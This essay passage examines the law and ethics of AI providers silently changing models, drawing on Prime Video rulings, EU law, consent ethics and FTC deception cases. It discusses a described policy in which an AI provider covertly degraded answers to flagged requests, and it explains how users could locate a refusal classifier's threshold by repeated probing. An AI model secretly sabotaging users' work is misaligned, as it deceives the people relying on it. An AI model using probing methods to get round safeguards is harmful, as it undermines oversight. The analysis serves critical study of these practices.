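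The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also gives British businesses some protection. A company that sells on its written standard terms can't use them to supply something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. The design studio that has no power to negotiate would therefore have more protection in London than in Los Angeles.

### Ads on Amazon Prime Video

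German courts are now dealing with a dispute over advertising on Amazon's Prime Video, a change that millions of people noticed. On January 3, 2024, Amazon emailed its German Prime members that films and series would carry a limited amount of advertising from February 5. Members were paying €8.99 a month and could avoid the ads for another €2.99. Those who did not pay extra also lost some high-quality picture and sound formats and a feature for watching together from different places. Amazon had given members a month's warning, so the dispute is about whether it had the right to make the change.

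The federation of German consumer organizations won the first ruling, LG München I's *Irreführung durch unwahre Angaben bei Änderung des Angebots beim Umfang der Werbeausstrahlung* (2025). The Munich Regional Court held that uninterrupted viewing was part of what members had bought, and that Amazon could not take it away without their consent. Amazon's terms allowed the range of available titles to change without notice, but the court held that this covered which films Amazon offered, not whether it interrupted them. The court also noted that the ad-free option cost almost a third of the membership fee, which suggested that the change was large. It found the email misleading because Amazon had implied that it did not need members' agreement. The court ordered Amazon to send a correction once the judgment becomes final.

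A separate class action had the opposite result in July 2026, in BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026). The Bavarian Supreme Court found no promise of ad-free films in the terms. Amazon had supplied them for years, but the judges refused to infer a duty from that practice, and thought they could find an implied agreement about quality only in a clear case. They rejected the complaint about picture quality partly because Amazon's terms expressly guaranteed neither resolution nor quality.

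The Bavarian judges also had to decide whether Prime Video still met the standard consumers could normally expect. They compared it with other streaming services after February 2024, when ads were common, and concluded that it did. If courts judged AI services this way, a provider that reduced quality would be safer when its competitors did too. Subscribers to all of them could end up with weaker models while each company still met the standard.

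The Munich ruling is better for subscribers because it makes what a company owes them depend partly on how it has actually provided the service. BayObLG reasonably worried that if everything a company does became a duty, the company could not try out a generous feature without having to keep it forever. An AI provider that temporarily let a model think for longer would have the same problem.

Article 19 applies even if a company never promised to keep its service the same, and it allows changes provided the company gives a reason and tells people. Neither court applied it. The Munich judges held that Germany's version covers only products supplied on a lasting basis and that Prime Video was not one. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's reference to services supplied "over a period of time", which seems to describe a monthly subscription. The Bavarian judges did not discuss the provision.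 They asked whether Amazon had broken a promise in the contract, whereas Article 19's conditions apply whenever a company modifies the service itself.

Article 19 also applies only to contracts made on or after January 1, 2022, so it could not have helped the many Prime members who joined earlier. The date does not exclude any ChatGPT subscribers, because OpenAI launched the product in November 2022.

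Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Gescheiterte Sammelklage*, a news agency report from July 17, 2026, puts the number of people in the class action at almost 324,000. Neither ruling was final at that point. The consumer center in Saxony had announced an appeal in its class action, and Amazon had already appealed the Munich ruling. The center is also pursuing the lawsuit described in heise online's *Advertising on Prime Video* to strip Amazon of €1.8 billion in profits from the change.

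Amazon has lost a related case about price. On October 1, 2026, n-tv's *BGH kippt Preiserhöhung bei Amazon-Prime* reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had overturned a 2022 increase in the Prime fee because Amazon had breached the rule that standard terms must be transparent. Millions of customers can now seek refunds, according to *Preiserhöhung gekippt*. An earlier judgment in the dispute, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records the objection that phrases such as "general price changes" did not let customers estimate future increases. One could object to "we may update our services" on similar grounds, although courts may be stricter about price than about quality.

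In 2025, however, a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a lawsuit by American Prime members over the same ads. The members argued that Amazon had in effect raised the price, but the judge treated the ads as a change in membership benefits, which Amazon's terms allowed.

### Five weeks of lower reasoning effort

Suppose a consumer pays $20 or €20 a month for a chatbot subscription with a named model. On March 1 the provider lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waits, and tells nobody. On April 5, after complaints, it explains the change and restores the old default. Throughout this period, subscribers could have selected high effort in a menu. The terms allow the provider to modify the service "to improve speed or manage demand", and the American version adds "at any time without notice".

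The American subscriber would probably lose a contract claim. Douglas and the American Law Institute's rule don't help the subscriber, because the provider did not rewrite its terms. Calling the provider's promise illusory might defeat an arbitration clause, but it would not establish a right to high effort. A good-faith argument is probably weak too, because faster answers are a legitimate purpose and a subscriber could have foreseen that the provider would adjust the balance between speed and quality. That argument might be stronger if internal messages showed that the provider was only trying to save money and expected nobody to notice. A sales page promising high effort would help much more, because the subscriber could then point to something the provider had failed to supply. Whether the silence was deceptive under consumer-protection law is a separate question.

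The small amount at stake would also discourage a lawsuit. Thirty-five days of the subscription cost about $23. If the weaker default made the service 10% less valuable, a subscriber lost about $2.30.

In the EU, the provider's stated reason is probably valid and the subscriber paid nothing extra, so the provider meets the first two conditions of Article 19. It fails the third because it told nobody about the change. The subscriber does not have to prove bad faith or show that the change was serious. The contract's permission to modify the service does not excuse the provider, because the duty to inform applies to modifications the contract allows.

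The provider also had to give advance notice if the harm was more than minor. When Anthropic made a similar change in Claude Code, its tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, but some users found the difference serious. The provider would point out that high effort was still in the menu, so anyone could have kept the old service for free. That defense is weak if subscribers did not know the default had changed and so had no reason to open the menu. If the right to cancel applied, it would last until May 5, thirty days after the provider's explanation. By then the old default would be back, and many subscribers would no longer want to leave.

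Subscribers would more likely want some money back, and European law is less certain on this. Article 19 contains no specific remedy for a modification that breaks its rules. Under the rest of the directive, consumers can get a price reduction for the weeks in which a service was not in conformity, and the provider has to prove conformity. A court following the Bavarian reasoning might still find that no reduction was due, because the contract had never promised high effort and medium effort was normal for chatbots. Under the Munich reasoning, a court could treat the effort level that subscribers had been getting as part of what they had bought.

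European subscribers would at least have a practical way to sue over small sums. In the Prime Video case, the Bavarian judges accepted that, if the service had been defective, every member who had not paid to avoid the ads would have lost the same amount each month, regardless of how much they watched or whether they watched at all. By the same reasoning, a consumer organization could claim the same amount for every subscriber on the lowered default without investigating what each had asked the chatbot. For a million subscribers, a loss of €2.30 each would total €2.3 million.

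## Consent in advance and openly announced secrecy

A clause allowing unannounced changes may well legally bind an American user, but the third premise also raises a moral question. Can someone who has agreed to unannounced changes fairly complain about a particular hidden one?

A defender of the provider can argue that the user gave blanket consent, which is agreement to whatever another party later decides in some area. Giving such consent is sometimes sensible. For example, a homeowner may let a decorator paint the hall any color because choosing is a chore and the decorator has better taste.

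Ordinary consent doesn't cover every detail either. In *Rethinking Informed Consent* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific, since any description of a medical procedure leaves something out. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, hasn't approved each stitch. The fact that users didn't know exactly what would change is therefore a weak objection to the third premise.

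But the general description must alert people to the kinds of change they might want to refuse. The homeowner who said "any color" accepted the risk of an ugly green, and will see it as soon as the paint is on the wall. The homeowner did not agree to let the decorator save money by skipping the primer, and won't find out until the paint peels two years later, when it is too late to object.

### Broad consent in biobanks

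Medical research offers the best case for letting people agree to things they will never hear about. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for researchers to use over many years. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and nobody could have told them which studies scientists would run in 2026. Asking every donor to consent to each new study would be slow and expensive, and many would find it a nuisance.

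Ethicists mostly defend broad consent for this purpose, not blanket consent. With broad consent, a donor agrees to a wide range of future studies, with limits on their topics or rules about who must approve them. The Common Rule, the American federal regulation on human research, allows broad consent for samples and data that can be traced to a person. The consent form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. If donors won't be told about particular studies, researchers must say so in the form and add that donors might have refused some of them.

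A provider could fairly cite this rule. Regulators who take consent seriously have accepted a form in which people in effect agree that their blood will be used in ways they won't be told about, including some they might not have liked. Anthropic's American clause on modification without notice looks rather similar.

A general reservation of the right to make changes, however, lacks the other safeguards recommended for broad consent. In 2015 the bioethicist Christine Grady and colleagues recommended combining broad consent with oversight of each later project and, where feasible, continuing communication with donors. UK Biobank reviews researchers' applications, publishes summaries of the projects it approves, and lets participants withdraw. A provider with a general reservation decides on each change by itself. Subscribers can withdraw by canceling, but a change they don't know about gives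 them no reason to consider doing so.

The donor also has less at stake in each study than the subscriber has in a hidden change. Research on a stored blood sample rarely affects the donor's life, and the main risks are a loss of privacy and a use the donor finds objectionable. A hidden change alters the service the subscriber pays for and relies on, which is a reason to ask for more specific consent than biobanks do.

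Vague wording has caused serious trouble even for stored blood. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that the project was about diabetes. The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university could argue that the form covered some of this work, but in 2010 it agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the samples.

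Broad consent seems enough to justify small, welcome changes to AI services, since hardly anyone would have refused them. It does much less to justify a change that a reasonable user would not have expected from the description and might well have refused.

### Agreeing to be deceived

In the original Fable 5 system card, Anthropic went beyond a general reservation of rights and announced the secrecy itself. Someone who read that passage and still subscribed had arguably agreed to the secrecy.

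Researchers have considered this kind of agreement carefully because some experiments require deception. For example, an investigator may need to give people a dummy pill and call it a painkiller to learn how far a pill's effect depends on what the patient expects. The usual remedy is debriefing, in which the investigator explains the deception afterwards. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, argue that debriefing is not enough, because people never got to decide whether to join a study that would deceive them. They compare it to compensation for negligence, which doesn't cancel the violation of a person's rights.

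Miller and colleagues propose an alternative called authorized deception. Before volunteers agree to take part, researchers tell them in the consent form that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", without revealing which aspects. An independent ethics committee would have to approve the study beforehand, after checking that the deception is necessary and that the research is valuable enough to justify it. Researchers would also have to debrief volunteers at the end. In the form, they assure volunteers that it describes the major risks and benefits accurately, so they can mislead volunteers about the purpose of a cream or a pill, but not about a serious danger.

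Investigators worried that warning volunteers about deception would make them suspicious and spoil the results. *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (Martin and Katz, 2010) tested this concern with 40 adults, most of them students, half of whom had read such a warning. All were told that the study was about a new anesthetic cream called Alevocaine, which was really a moisturizer. The experimenter applied it to one patch of skin and an openly labeled control cream to another, then heated both patches. During the first rounds, the experimenter secretly used less heat on the Alevocaine patch so that the cream seemed to work. In the final round, both patches got the same heat.

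Both groups still felt less pain with the fake anesthetic, by an average of 1.05 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the warned group and 1.40 in the other. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Nobody refused to take part or withdrew their data afterwards. Of the 20 people who got the warning, 90% reported feeling curious about it and 30% anxious.

With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the warning. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the warning could have reduced the placebo effect by as much as 1.6 points, or increased it by almost a point. The experiment shows that the deception can still work after a warning, but it doesn't rule out that the warning weakens the placebo effect.

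The volunteers' preferences are also hard to interpret. In the warned group, 19 of 20 were content to have had the warning, and 13 clearly preferred it. In the other group, 17 of 20 would not have preferred a warning. This second result gives a provider only weak evidence that people don't much mind undisclosed deception. Ten of those 17 reasoned that a warning would have spoiled the study, and Martin and Katz suggest that some people may have played down their annoyance in front of the experimenter who had just fooled them. The volunteers had also lost very little, since the deception only concerned a cream they didn't need.

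Some critics doubt that advance consent can make deception legitimate. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, points out that it is hard to give informed consent to a particular deception, because knowing about it usually defeats its purpose. Um also criticizes Wendler and Miller's condition that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, because researchers can only guess what would affect it, and even a reasonable guess will be wrong about some people. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the same worry about patients with different ethical, religious or personal concerns. It adds that people who know there is a deception will try to guess what it is.

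One way around the problem is to tell someone else the secret. In 1978 the philosopher Alan Soble suggested that volunteers could let a trusted friend or relative hear the full details and decide for them. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* defends a form of indirect consent as a way for some deceived participants to choose rationally and autonomously. An AI company could similarly let an organization that users trust inspect a covert safeguard, though few users have such an organization in mind.

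The original Fable 5 policy only partly resembles authorized deception. Anthropic's announcement was more precise than the model consent form, but probably few customers saw it, whereas Martin and Katz's experimenter also read the warning aloud. The passage mentioned no independent committee, and the company did not offer to tell users later which of their answers it had weakened.

Users also have a different relationship to the company than research volunteers have to investigators. A volunteer in a pain study comes to help with research and goes home when it ends. Miller and colleagues concede that deception is much harder to defend when the investigator is also the volunteer's own doctor. They criticize a study of 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome in which the patients' usual gastroenterologist carried out the deception. Someone who asks an AI model to fix their code is more like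 a patient, because they came for help and expect to use what they get.

Still, a provider could meet these conditions by putting a plain warning on the sign-up screen, getting outside approval and notifying people afterwards. Someone who accepted that arrangement when a comparable service was available elsewhere would have little reason to complain of deception. The provider might lose customers, just as researchers fear losing participants. Miller and colleagues have a good answer to those researchers. If people won't join once they know about the deception, they argue, this is evidence that people don't want to be deceived, and so a reason to doubt that hiding it was legitimate.

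### Facebook's data policy as consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 people without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether moods spread between friends. Facebook's News Feed already selected which of their friends' posts people saw. For some users, the company gave each post containing a positive word a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time they viewed the feed. For others, it did the same with posts containing a negative word.

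People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, about one fewer per thousand. In their paper, the researchers wrote that all users had agreed to Facebook's data use policy, "constituting informed consent for this research".

This is an almost pure example of the third premise, and many people rejected it. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that participants had given no consent beyond the standard terms and that no outsiders had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to oversee the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the reaction surprised Facebook, the researchers and the journal, and that Facebook and Kramer apologized.

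In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief was more cautious than the critics. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and the journal left the paper in place. But Verma called it a matter of concern that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

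Even if accepting a policy can count as consent, this policy was a poor basis for it, because the version users had accepted before the experiment did not mention research. *Forbes* reported in 2014 that Facebook had added research to the listed uses of people's data in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

Some of the outrage was less well founded. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that Facebook could have imposed either version of the feed on everyone as a routine design decision, and few people would have asked about consent. It seems odd to object only when a company tries to measure the effects. Her argument is persuasive against treating every product test as an ethical scandal, and AI companies also need to compare versions. But it doesn't support the researchers' claim about informed consent. If a routine change to the feed was acceptable, that was because it didn't require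 informed consent, not because people had consented by accepting a data policy.

### Secrets people know about and secrets nobody suspects

Secrecy can also be justified without consent. Many people never agreed to unmarked police cars but accept them because the practice is public and they think it is fair. Immanuel Kant proposed a test along these lines in 1795, under which a political action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that this test is only negative, so a principle that passes may still be wrong for other reasons.

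The test allows some secrets because it applies to the principle behind an act, not to each act. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would defeat its purpose, but they can publicly defend the general principle of surprise raids. It is hard to decide how general the principle should be. "We may change the service" passes easily, but "We will answer this customer's next question with deliberately bad code" fails because the customer would ignore the answer. The philosopher David Luban noticed this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it open.

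Luban also suggested that failing the test is weak evidence of injustice if publicity would ruin a policy only because people are lazy or confused. The evidence is stronger if people would resist for morally good reasons. Publishing the Fable 5 policy did not make the safeguards technically useless, since nobody could tell when they were operating. Public anger stopped them, and part of that anger came from researchers who objected to receiving secretly damaged work from a product they had paid for. That is a good moral reason to resist, unlike a rival's wish to break the rules undetected.

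The political scientist Dennis Thompson proposed a practical version of the test for democracies. Under what he called second-order publicity, a government may keep some secrets if the rules for keeping them are public and open to debate. The United States, for instance, publishes the order that governs how officials classify documents, but not the classified documents themselves. The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) similarly proposes that there should be no secrets about the scope of confidential legal rules.

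How much the public rule reveals matters a great deal. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) distinguishes shallow secrets, which people know exist, from deep secrets, which they don't suspect. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work but not what the boss said, the secret is shallow, whereas if she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is deep. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had introduced the distinction for private dealings such as contracts. She argued that deep secrets are presumptively unjust because their targets can't protect themselves or even decide whether to investigate.

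Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper when fewer people know it exists, when those who know are all alike, when they know little about it, and when they find out late. He also warns that almost any secret looks shallow when described generally enough. For example, everyone in 1942 knew that the American government was developing weapons in secret, but this did not prepare them for radiation experiments on human subjects.

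A general reservation of the right to change a model has the same defect. Everyone knows that ChatGPT and Claude change, but this makes each change unsurprising only in a very loose sense. A subscriber who knew only this had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January, so the change was a deep secret for them until it appeared in the release notes.

Four familiar or simple practices show how much more there is to judge than whether the public knows a secret exists:

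| Practice | What people know in advance | What they learn when it affects them |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked police car | Some cars on the road belong to the police | The officer stops them and names the offense |
| Mystery shopper | Some customers may be evaluating the staff | Usually a report or a talk with the manager, later |
| Silently weakened answer | At most, that the provider does this on certain subjects | Nothing |
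| Visible refusal | The provider blocks some requests | That it has blocked this one |

Unmarked police cars easily pass the publicity test. Announcing that they exist makes them more useful, since drivers slow down when any car might be a police car. Drivers who do nothing wrong lose nothing from the secrecy. It also ends when the police act, so a driver who gets a ticket can contest it in court.

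Mystery shopping involves more deception, because the shopper poses as a customer to grade the cashier. An employer can reduce the problem by telling staff that it uses mystery shoppers. The cashier isn't relying on the shopper for anything important, and serving one is much like serving any other customer. The practice becomes harder to defend if the employer dismisses someone over a visit and won't tell them what the shopper reported.

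A provider that visibly refuses a request still keeps a shallow secret. It doesn't have to publish its classifier or explain exactly which words triggered it. The user learns only that the provider blocked the request, but that is enough for them to rephrase it, complain or try another company.

The policy of silently weakening answers was a shallow secret to AI researchers who had read the Fable 5 card, which described it fairly well, but a deep secret to most other customers until the news coverage. Scheppele thought people could respond to a shallow secret by deciding to look for the missing information, but even the researchers could not do that. Publicity about a policy helps people debate it, but doesn't protect someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

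### The case for covert safeguards

Anthropic says it hides the safeguards because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses, and this is a serious argument. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for suspicion and blocks everything above a secret threshold. A violator who can make a request sound slightly more or less suspicious can locate the threshold to within a point in seven attempts, by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Real classifiers are more complicated, but when refusals are visible, the violator can still see whether each attempt was blocked.

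If flagged requests get somewhat worse answers instead, a violator learns less from each attempt, because models also give bad answers for ordinary reasons. The violator has to repeat the test many times and grade the results. A poor answer may also keep violators busy for days, whereas a refusal sends them straight to another account or supplier.

Innocent users may benefit too, since a company can make a hidden rule narrower than a visible one. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, and a student with a homework problem might well prefer a hidden rule that never affects them to a visible one that often does.

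The law sometimes requires secrecy of this kind. American banks must report suspected money laundering to the government and may not tell the customer they have done so. In Britain, telling the customer is a crime in many cases. Few people think a bank wrongs a suspected launderer by keeping quiet. If AI models can help people do great harm, it may seem perverse to give those people more warning than banks give suspected launderers.

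Companies also routinely train models to avoid certain subjects or respond cautiously, and users get no notice when this training affects an answer. On this view, a covert safeguard is just a more targeted version of a practice people already accept.

The argument about training is the weakest of these. A model's trained habits apply to everyone who uses it, so reviewers can test them and customers can compare experiences. A safeguard that operates only on selected requests gives other users a worse product without affecting the reviewers' results.

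The comparison with banks supports keeping some actions secret from users, but it doesn't support sabotage. A bank may file a report without telling the customer, or delay a payment, but it doesn't give the customer counterfeit notes. Legislators also made the rule publicly, and government agencies decide what to do with the report. Anthropic, by contrast, would have written the rule, identified the suspects and applied the penalty itself.

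The argument about probing is much better, though it applies least to the most capable violators. A rival laboratory can give Fable 5 problems with known solutions, vary the wording and measure how often the code fails. A university engineer with one problem and no known solution can't do this, so a covert safeguard might mislead the engineer for longer than the rival.

Anthropic's own choices also suggest that secrecy was not essential. Someone trying to make a pathogen has at least as much reason to probe a safeguard's boundary as someone building a language model, but the company used visible fallback for biology and cybersecurity from the start. The company would reply that visible safeguards take longer to make robust. That explains why it might hide a safeguard temporarily, but it could also have waited or accepted a cruder visible filter like the one it adopted two days later.

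### Who pays when the safeguard is wrong

A safeguard that affects only a small share of traffic could still mostly affect innocent people, because violators are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests come from violators, and a very good classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.02% of the other requests, which is about 200. It would flag 290 requests in total, or about 0.03% of traffic, and more than two thirds of them would be innocent. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's real error rate may have been much better.

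When a safeguard is visible, some of those 200 people complain, which is one of the best ways for the company to discover that its classifier is bad. A covert safeguard removes this feedback because nobody knows there is anything to complain about.

A defender could accept all this and still argue that the visible version is worse overall. Suppose it has to be cruder, so it wrongly flags 2,000 requests instead of 200. Ten times as many innocent people are affected, but each of them gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model. The covert version is better only if a secretly weakened answer does less than ten times as much harm as a visible downgrade. That might be true for a casual question, but the harm is far more than ten times as great for an engineer who starts a week of training on expensive computers with code that Anthropic has secretly made worse.

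People who rely on bad output can also reach false conclusions about the world. A researcher might abandon a new training method because the model's faulty code produced poor results, then tell colleagues that the method doesn't work. People know how to work around a tool's refusal, but they can't correct for a fault they don't know about.

The safeguard also harms users who never trigger it. Anyone in the field who knows about the policy has to wonder whether a strange answer is an honest mistake, much as volunteers in an authorized deception try to guess where the lie is. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world with his own professional work. He also worried that a company could use the same method to silently manipulate a workplace when it judged some use unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this. That worry is speculative,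 but the loss of trust is real, and the 0.03% figure does not include it.

Secrecy also takes away the user's chance to go elsewhere. Someone whose request the provider visibly blocks can use an older model, download an open one, pay a competitor or ask a colleague. The defender can rightly answer that, for violators, preventing this is part of the point. But an innocent user ends up paying for bad help when better help was available. This objection would be weaker if every provider blocked the same requests, although a user who knew about the block could still do the work by hand.

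Together, these replies defeat the claim that few people are affected, which is based only on the number of requests the safeguard touches and leaves out both the severity of the errors and everyone else's doubts. They don't defeat the argument about probing, because visible limits do help violators. Making the limits visible also means that more harmless requests get blocked. A provider that accepts this can still keep a good deal secret. It can hide the classifier's threshold, give a vague reason for a refusal, limit how many times an account can try again, and investigate suspicious accounts without warning them.

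A covert measure against a particular person may also be justified in rare cases, for example when investigators have strong evidence that someone is trying to build a weapon and a refusal would alert them. The safeguards on authorized deception would fit such a case fairly well, with outside approval beforehand and an explanation afterwards to anyone who turned out to be innocent. The same argument is harder to make for an automatic filter on requests about training pipelines. If Anthropic had strong evidence that an account belonged to a competitor breaking its rules, it could close the account.

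## When a disclosed practice still deceives

The fourth premise is that a change is legitimate if the user agreed to it by accepting the terms. If "legitimate" means "not deceptive", the premise is false under American consumer law. A company can break the law by misleading customers about a practice even if an enforceable contract describes that practice.

### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center often skeptical of regulation, quotes the test's three elements in a comment to the agency. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer. Second, the FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer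 "acting reasonably in the circumstances". Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or buys.

The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim actually deceived anyone. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that good motives are no defense either.

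Even a true statement can deceive. In the 1980s Kraft promoted its cheese slices as a source of calcium by advertising that each one was made from five ounces of milk. The claim was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. Kraft later added a line with the correct figure. The FTC still found the ads deceptive, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld its order in 1992.

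The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to fine print in FTC v. Cyberspace.com (2006). Several companies had mailed people checks, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. Fewer than 1% of the 225,000 people and businesses the companies billed ever logged on. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though it disclosed the terms, because most of what recipients saw suggested otherwise.

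Whether a practice is deceptive depends on what a reasonable person would believe after seeing the product's name, its advertising and what appears on the screen, as well as the terms. A checkbox can establish whether a user accepted the terms and still leave that belief unchanged.

### Sears, AT&T and Apple

Three well-known disputes involved companies that had disclosed something about the practice at issue. All three settled without a ruling on whether the disclosure was adequate, so they show what enforcers and plaintiffs were willing to argue, not what the law requires.

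The Sears case is the closest match to the argument that disclosure is enough. In 2007 Sears began inviting some visitors to its websites to join an online community. It offered them $10 to keep "research software" on their computers for at least a month. Sears told them the software would track their online browsing, but it recorded nearly everything they did on the internet, including details of their bank statements, prescriptions and web-based email. The license agreement disclosed this, but only from about the 75th line of a scroll box that showed ten lines at a time. Users had to tick a checkbox confirming that they had read and accepted the agreement before they could continue.

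Sears had specifically described the tracking in its license agreement, and its customers had accepted the agreement in a way that courts routinely enforce. The FTC alleged in 2009 that Sears had still deceived them, because the invitation suggested much less tracking than the software did. Sears settled without admitting a violation. It agreed to destroy the data and to describe any future tracking prominently, outside the license agreement. A typical AI provider's clause about changes to the service is much less informative than the Sears license, which at least described the practice.

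In 2011, AT&T began slowing the connections of customers on "unlimited" mobile data plans who used more than a certain amount in a month, in some cases as little as two gigabytes. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had slowed data for more than 3.5 million customers, often by 80% to 90%, without adequately telling them. AT&T replied that it had put notices in bills, issued a national press release and sent customers text messages before slowing their connections.

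An AI provider that had published a release note and sent an email would make much the same defense. No court decided whether AT&T's defense was valid. The parties mostly disputed whether the FTC had authority over a phone company in this area, and in 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that it did. AT&T settled the next year for $60 million, again without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to disclose speed limits prominently whenever it called a plan unlimited. AT&T's main difficulty was the word "unlimited", which created an expectation that every later notice had to correct.

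In January 2017, Apple released an update that reduced the peak speed of some older iPhones to prevent worn batteries from making them shut down suddenly. It later added to its release notes that the update "improves power management during peak workloads". This was true, and preventing shutdowns was a good reason for the change, but few owners could have learned from the note that their phones would be slower. In December 2017, the founder of a company that makes speed-testing software published results that revealed the slowdowns, and Apple confirmed them within days.

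The slowdown was plausibly material because it could affect an expensive decision. Owners who thought their phones were simply getting old might buy new ones when a $79 battery would have restored the speed. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action and $113 million to settle with more than 30 state attorneys general. It denied wrongdoing in both cases. An AI subscriber could make a similar mistake by moving to a more expensive plan because a hidden change made the old one worse.

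### The FTC's 2024 warnings

On February 13, 2024, the FTC's staff warned AI companies about quietly changing their terms (Phan, Capurso and Ostroff, 2024, *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could be Unfair*). The warning concerned companies that had promised to protect customers' data and now wanted to train AI models on it. Such a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively, the FTC said, if it loosened its data practices and informed people only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The agency gave the example of Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The FTC had charged it with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers, to allow it to share their data.

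The warning is about data, so applying it to a model's behavior takes some care. Gateway collected information under one promise and then tried to replace that promise. A provider whose terms have always allowed changes to the service may never have promised in those terms to keep it the same, but it may have made a promise elsewhere. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes a related warning in which the FTC told AI companies to keep their commitments wherever they made them, including in promotional materials. The agency added that omitting a material fact could matter as much as making a promise, and it warned companies not to put key disclosures in legalese, in fine print or behind hyperlinks.

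### The 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency approved its publication by a 2-0 vote (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue such a statement, mainly to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require companies to alter AI outputs.

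According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC infers from AI companies' advertising that they have promised, explicitly or implicitly, to aim for the best output their technology and resources allow. The agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and similar marketing by OpenAI and xAI. Under this theory, a company that deliberately steers its model toward another goal without telling users may be deceiving them. The FTC also cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers.

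"Steering" here covers training and other design choices as well as adjusting a model's activations, the term's technical meaning. The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct what its developers see as historical injustices. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists other possible cases, including altering outputs in response to public pressure or to avoid liability under a state law.

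The FTC excludes ordinary errors, so a developer does not breach Section 5 merely because its model invents a court case due to technical limitations. The developer could still be liable for lying about how often this happens, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*.

A company may pursue goals other than accuracy if it tells users clearly, but the FTC would not accept a disclaimer "buried in terms of service". A single notice that the company later hides in fine print would probably fail too. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) adds that a disclosure must be more prominent the more the company's practice differs from what users would otherwise expect. If the FTC applied this standard to hidden changes, a general reservation in the terms would be almost no defense against a claim of deception.

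That standard is still a proposal. The comment period ended on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the agency intends to use its existing powers, and courts could disagree with it.

### What supporters and critics made of it

The basic idea has support from people who disagree about much of the rest. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). Sayyed thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when it pursues goals materially different from those they reasonably expect. Sayyed also thinks the proposal's treatment of buried disclaimers follows settled law, but objects to most of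 what the FTC builds on it.

Many critics focus on free speech. The technology and civil liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue in their *Comments* (2026) that developers exercise editorial judgment when they decide how a model should answer. They ask readers to imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because newspapers claim to report the truth, they must drop any undisclosed ideological aims or print a prominent disclaimer. ICLE makes a similar argument, comparing chatbots to search engines and social media feeds. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) distinguishes uses of AI that involve protected speech or editorial activity from uses that do not.

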